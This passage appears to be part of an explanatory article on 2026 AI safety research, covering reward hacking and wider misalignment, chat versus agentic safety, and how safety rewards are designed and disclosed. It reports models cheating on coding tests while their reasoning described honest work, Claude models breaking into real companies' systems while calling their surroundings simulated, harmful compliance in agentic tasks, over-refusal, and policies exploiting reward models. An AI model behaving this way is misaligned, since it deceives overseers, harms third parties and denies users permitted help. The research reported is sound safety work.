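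The reproduction also tested prevention by training some models in the same way but without opportunities to cheat. With the invented documents, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model was significantly more misaligned when it could cheat than when it could not. The difference was less clear for the 7-billion-parameter model because even the version that could not cheat became slightly misaligned. When the researchers combined the documents with the prompt, three models became more misaligned than the comparison models, and the largest GPT-OSS model became less misaligned. Closing the loopholes prevents the cheating by design, and in most of these cases it was also associated with less misbehaviour elsewhere, but the size of the benefit depends heavily on the model.

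With a stronger KL penalty (a coefficient of 0.02), models more often cheated without mentioning it in their chain of thought, which still described an honest attempt at the problem. The researchers suspect that this partly explains why misalignment was lower in those runs. It would also make the cheating harder to catch for developers who rely on reading the reasoning.

Teaching a model that cheating is harmless does not seem to be a substitute for preventing it. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tried this by training models on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The models then trained on 103 coding problems that they could pass by cheating, while a comparison group trained on the same problems with the loopholes closed. The documents did not prevent the wider misalignment.

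### Safety in chat and safety in action

Other evidence suggests that safety in chat is a poor guide to safety in agentic tasks generally, not only in models that have learned to cheat, like those in Anthropic's experiments. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that developers' safety training may not carry over to complex agentic settings. When the researchers applied safety training themselves, the gains survived later training for helpfulness, although most earlier work had found that further training reduces safety.

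*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reports that extra safety training can reduce or increase harmful misalignment, depending on the design of the training environment.

A broader comparison comes from the US company Reflection AI, which released Beam, a model with 501 billion parameters, in November 2026. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) tests it and 12 other open models with harmful requests in chat. It also tests them in simulated agentic tasks, where another language model plays a user who starts with a legitimate request and gradually pushes towards a harmful goal. The chat figures here are averages over 15 categories of harm:

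| Model | Refused or redirected harmful chat requests | Went along with harm in agentic tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Beam | 88.9% | 14.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.1% | 47.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 74.7% | 7.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 70.0% | 4.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.8% | 13.7% |

GPT-OSS-120B refused far more in chat than DeepSeek V4 Pro, but complied with harmful requests more than three times as often in agentic tasks. Beam refused the most in chat, but five of the other 12 models did better in the agentic test. The two columns don't cover quite the same harms, because the agentic tasks left out weapons and cyberattacks, but the chat results still didn't predict the agentic ones.

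Reflection included agentic tasks in its safety training, which may be why Beam did better than many of its rivals on agentic tests. Beam never took an unsafe action when a test presented it with one directly. The 14.5% comes from the longer conversations, in which the simulated user could adapt its requests to Beam's replies.

In an assessment of four security incidents, Anthropic reports that Claude models broke into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. A configuration error had given the models internet access, although their prompts stated that they had none. Claude Mythos 5 continued to describe its surroundings as simulated despite strong evidence that they were real. Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed the potential for misbehaviour this severe.

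In a later simulation of the same situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic found no single cause of the biased reasoning in the model's training, and the reasoning did not become more common during reinforcement learning, so these incidents are not evidence that reward hacking produced it. But adding more alignment tasks to reinforcement learning did reduce it on a test not used in training. Safety training can therefore carry over to new situations, at least when it covers a wide enough range of tasks.

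### What a safety reward costs, and what developers disclose

The recent Beam report also describes a safety reward inside a full training system. Reflection trained one model for agentic work and another for alignment, then trained the final model to imitate both. Safety tasks made up a fixed 5% of the alignment model's reinforcement learning and included single requests, longer conversations, jailbreaks and tasks with tools. A language model judged each answer with extra context, such as the harmful request hidden in a jailbreak. An answer to a harmful request passed if the model refused or redirected the user, and an answer to a harmless request passed if the model complied.

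Only one task in six was harmless, so a policy that refused everything would have passed the other five. During reinforcement learning, refusal of harmful requests rose by 8.3% in relative terms, but over-refusal also increased, with compliance with harmless requests falling by 10.5%. The final stage, in which the released model learned from both specialists, restored most of the lost compliance but reversed about half of the gain in refusals of harmful requests.

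Beam's remaining over-refusal is mostly on sensitive subjects. It complied with 87.7% of clearly harmless requests related to the categories of harm, and with 70.8% of those in a grey area. On 100,000 ordinary prompts from WildChat, it refused only 2.3%, about the same as other open models. Increasing the alignment model from 100 to 501 billion parameters, with the same data, nearly halved over-refusal in an early test, but the larger model handled slightly fewer harmful requests correctly.

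Policies could still exploit learned rewards at this scale. When Reflection first tried to train for helpfulness, quality peaked early and then collapsed as the policy exploited the reward model. The company switched to a stronger judge and harder comparison answers, subtracted a penalty for length, and added two graders that lowered the reward for padding and for withholding an answer. It also collected new human judgements every two weeks. In the final run, quality rose throughout. Human raters preferred Beam to a rival model 56.3% of the time, compared with the 56.5% predicted by an automatic test.

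Reflection repeatedly repaired one reward model instead of averaging several. DeepSeek likewise used one reward model for helpfulness and one for safety. Reflection used a panel of three language models to grade some of its biology tests, but not to train the policy.

Developers vary in how much they publish. Reflection gives the share of safety tasks, the ratio of harmful to harmless prompts and the rule for passing. DeepSeek gives the size of its datasets and the number of steps. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that the company clarified its description of the training data and safety in response to peer reviewers. OpenAI has published formulas for two of its safety rewards. Other disclosures concern the finished model's behaviour. Anthropic's (2026) system card for Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, lists reward hacking among the behaviours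 investigated. Outsiders can learn from such test results that a model cheats, but they would need the details of the reward to work out why.
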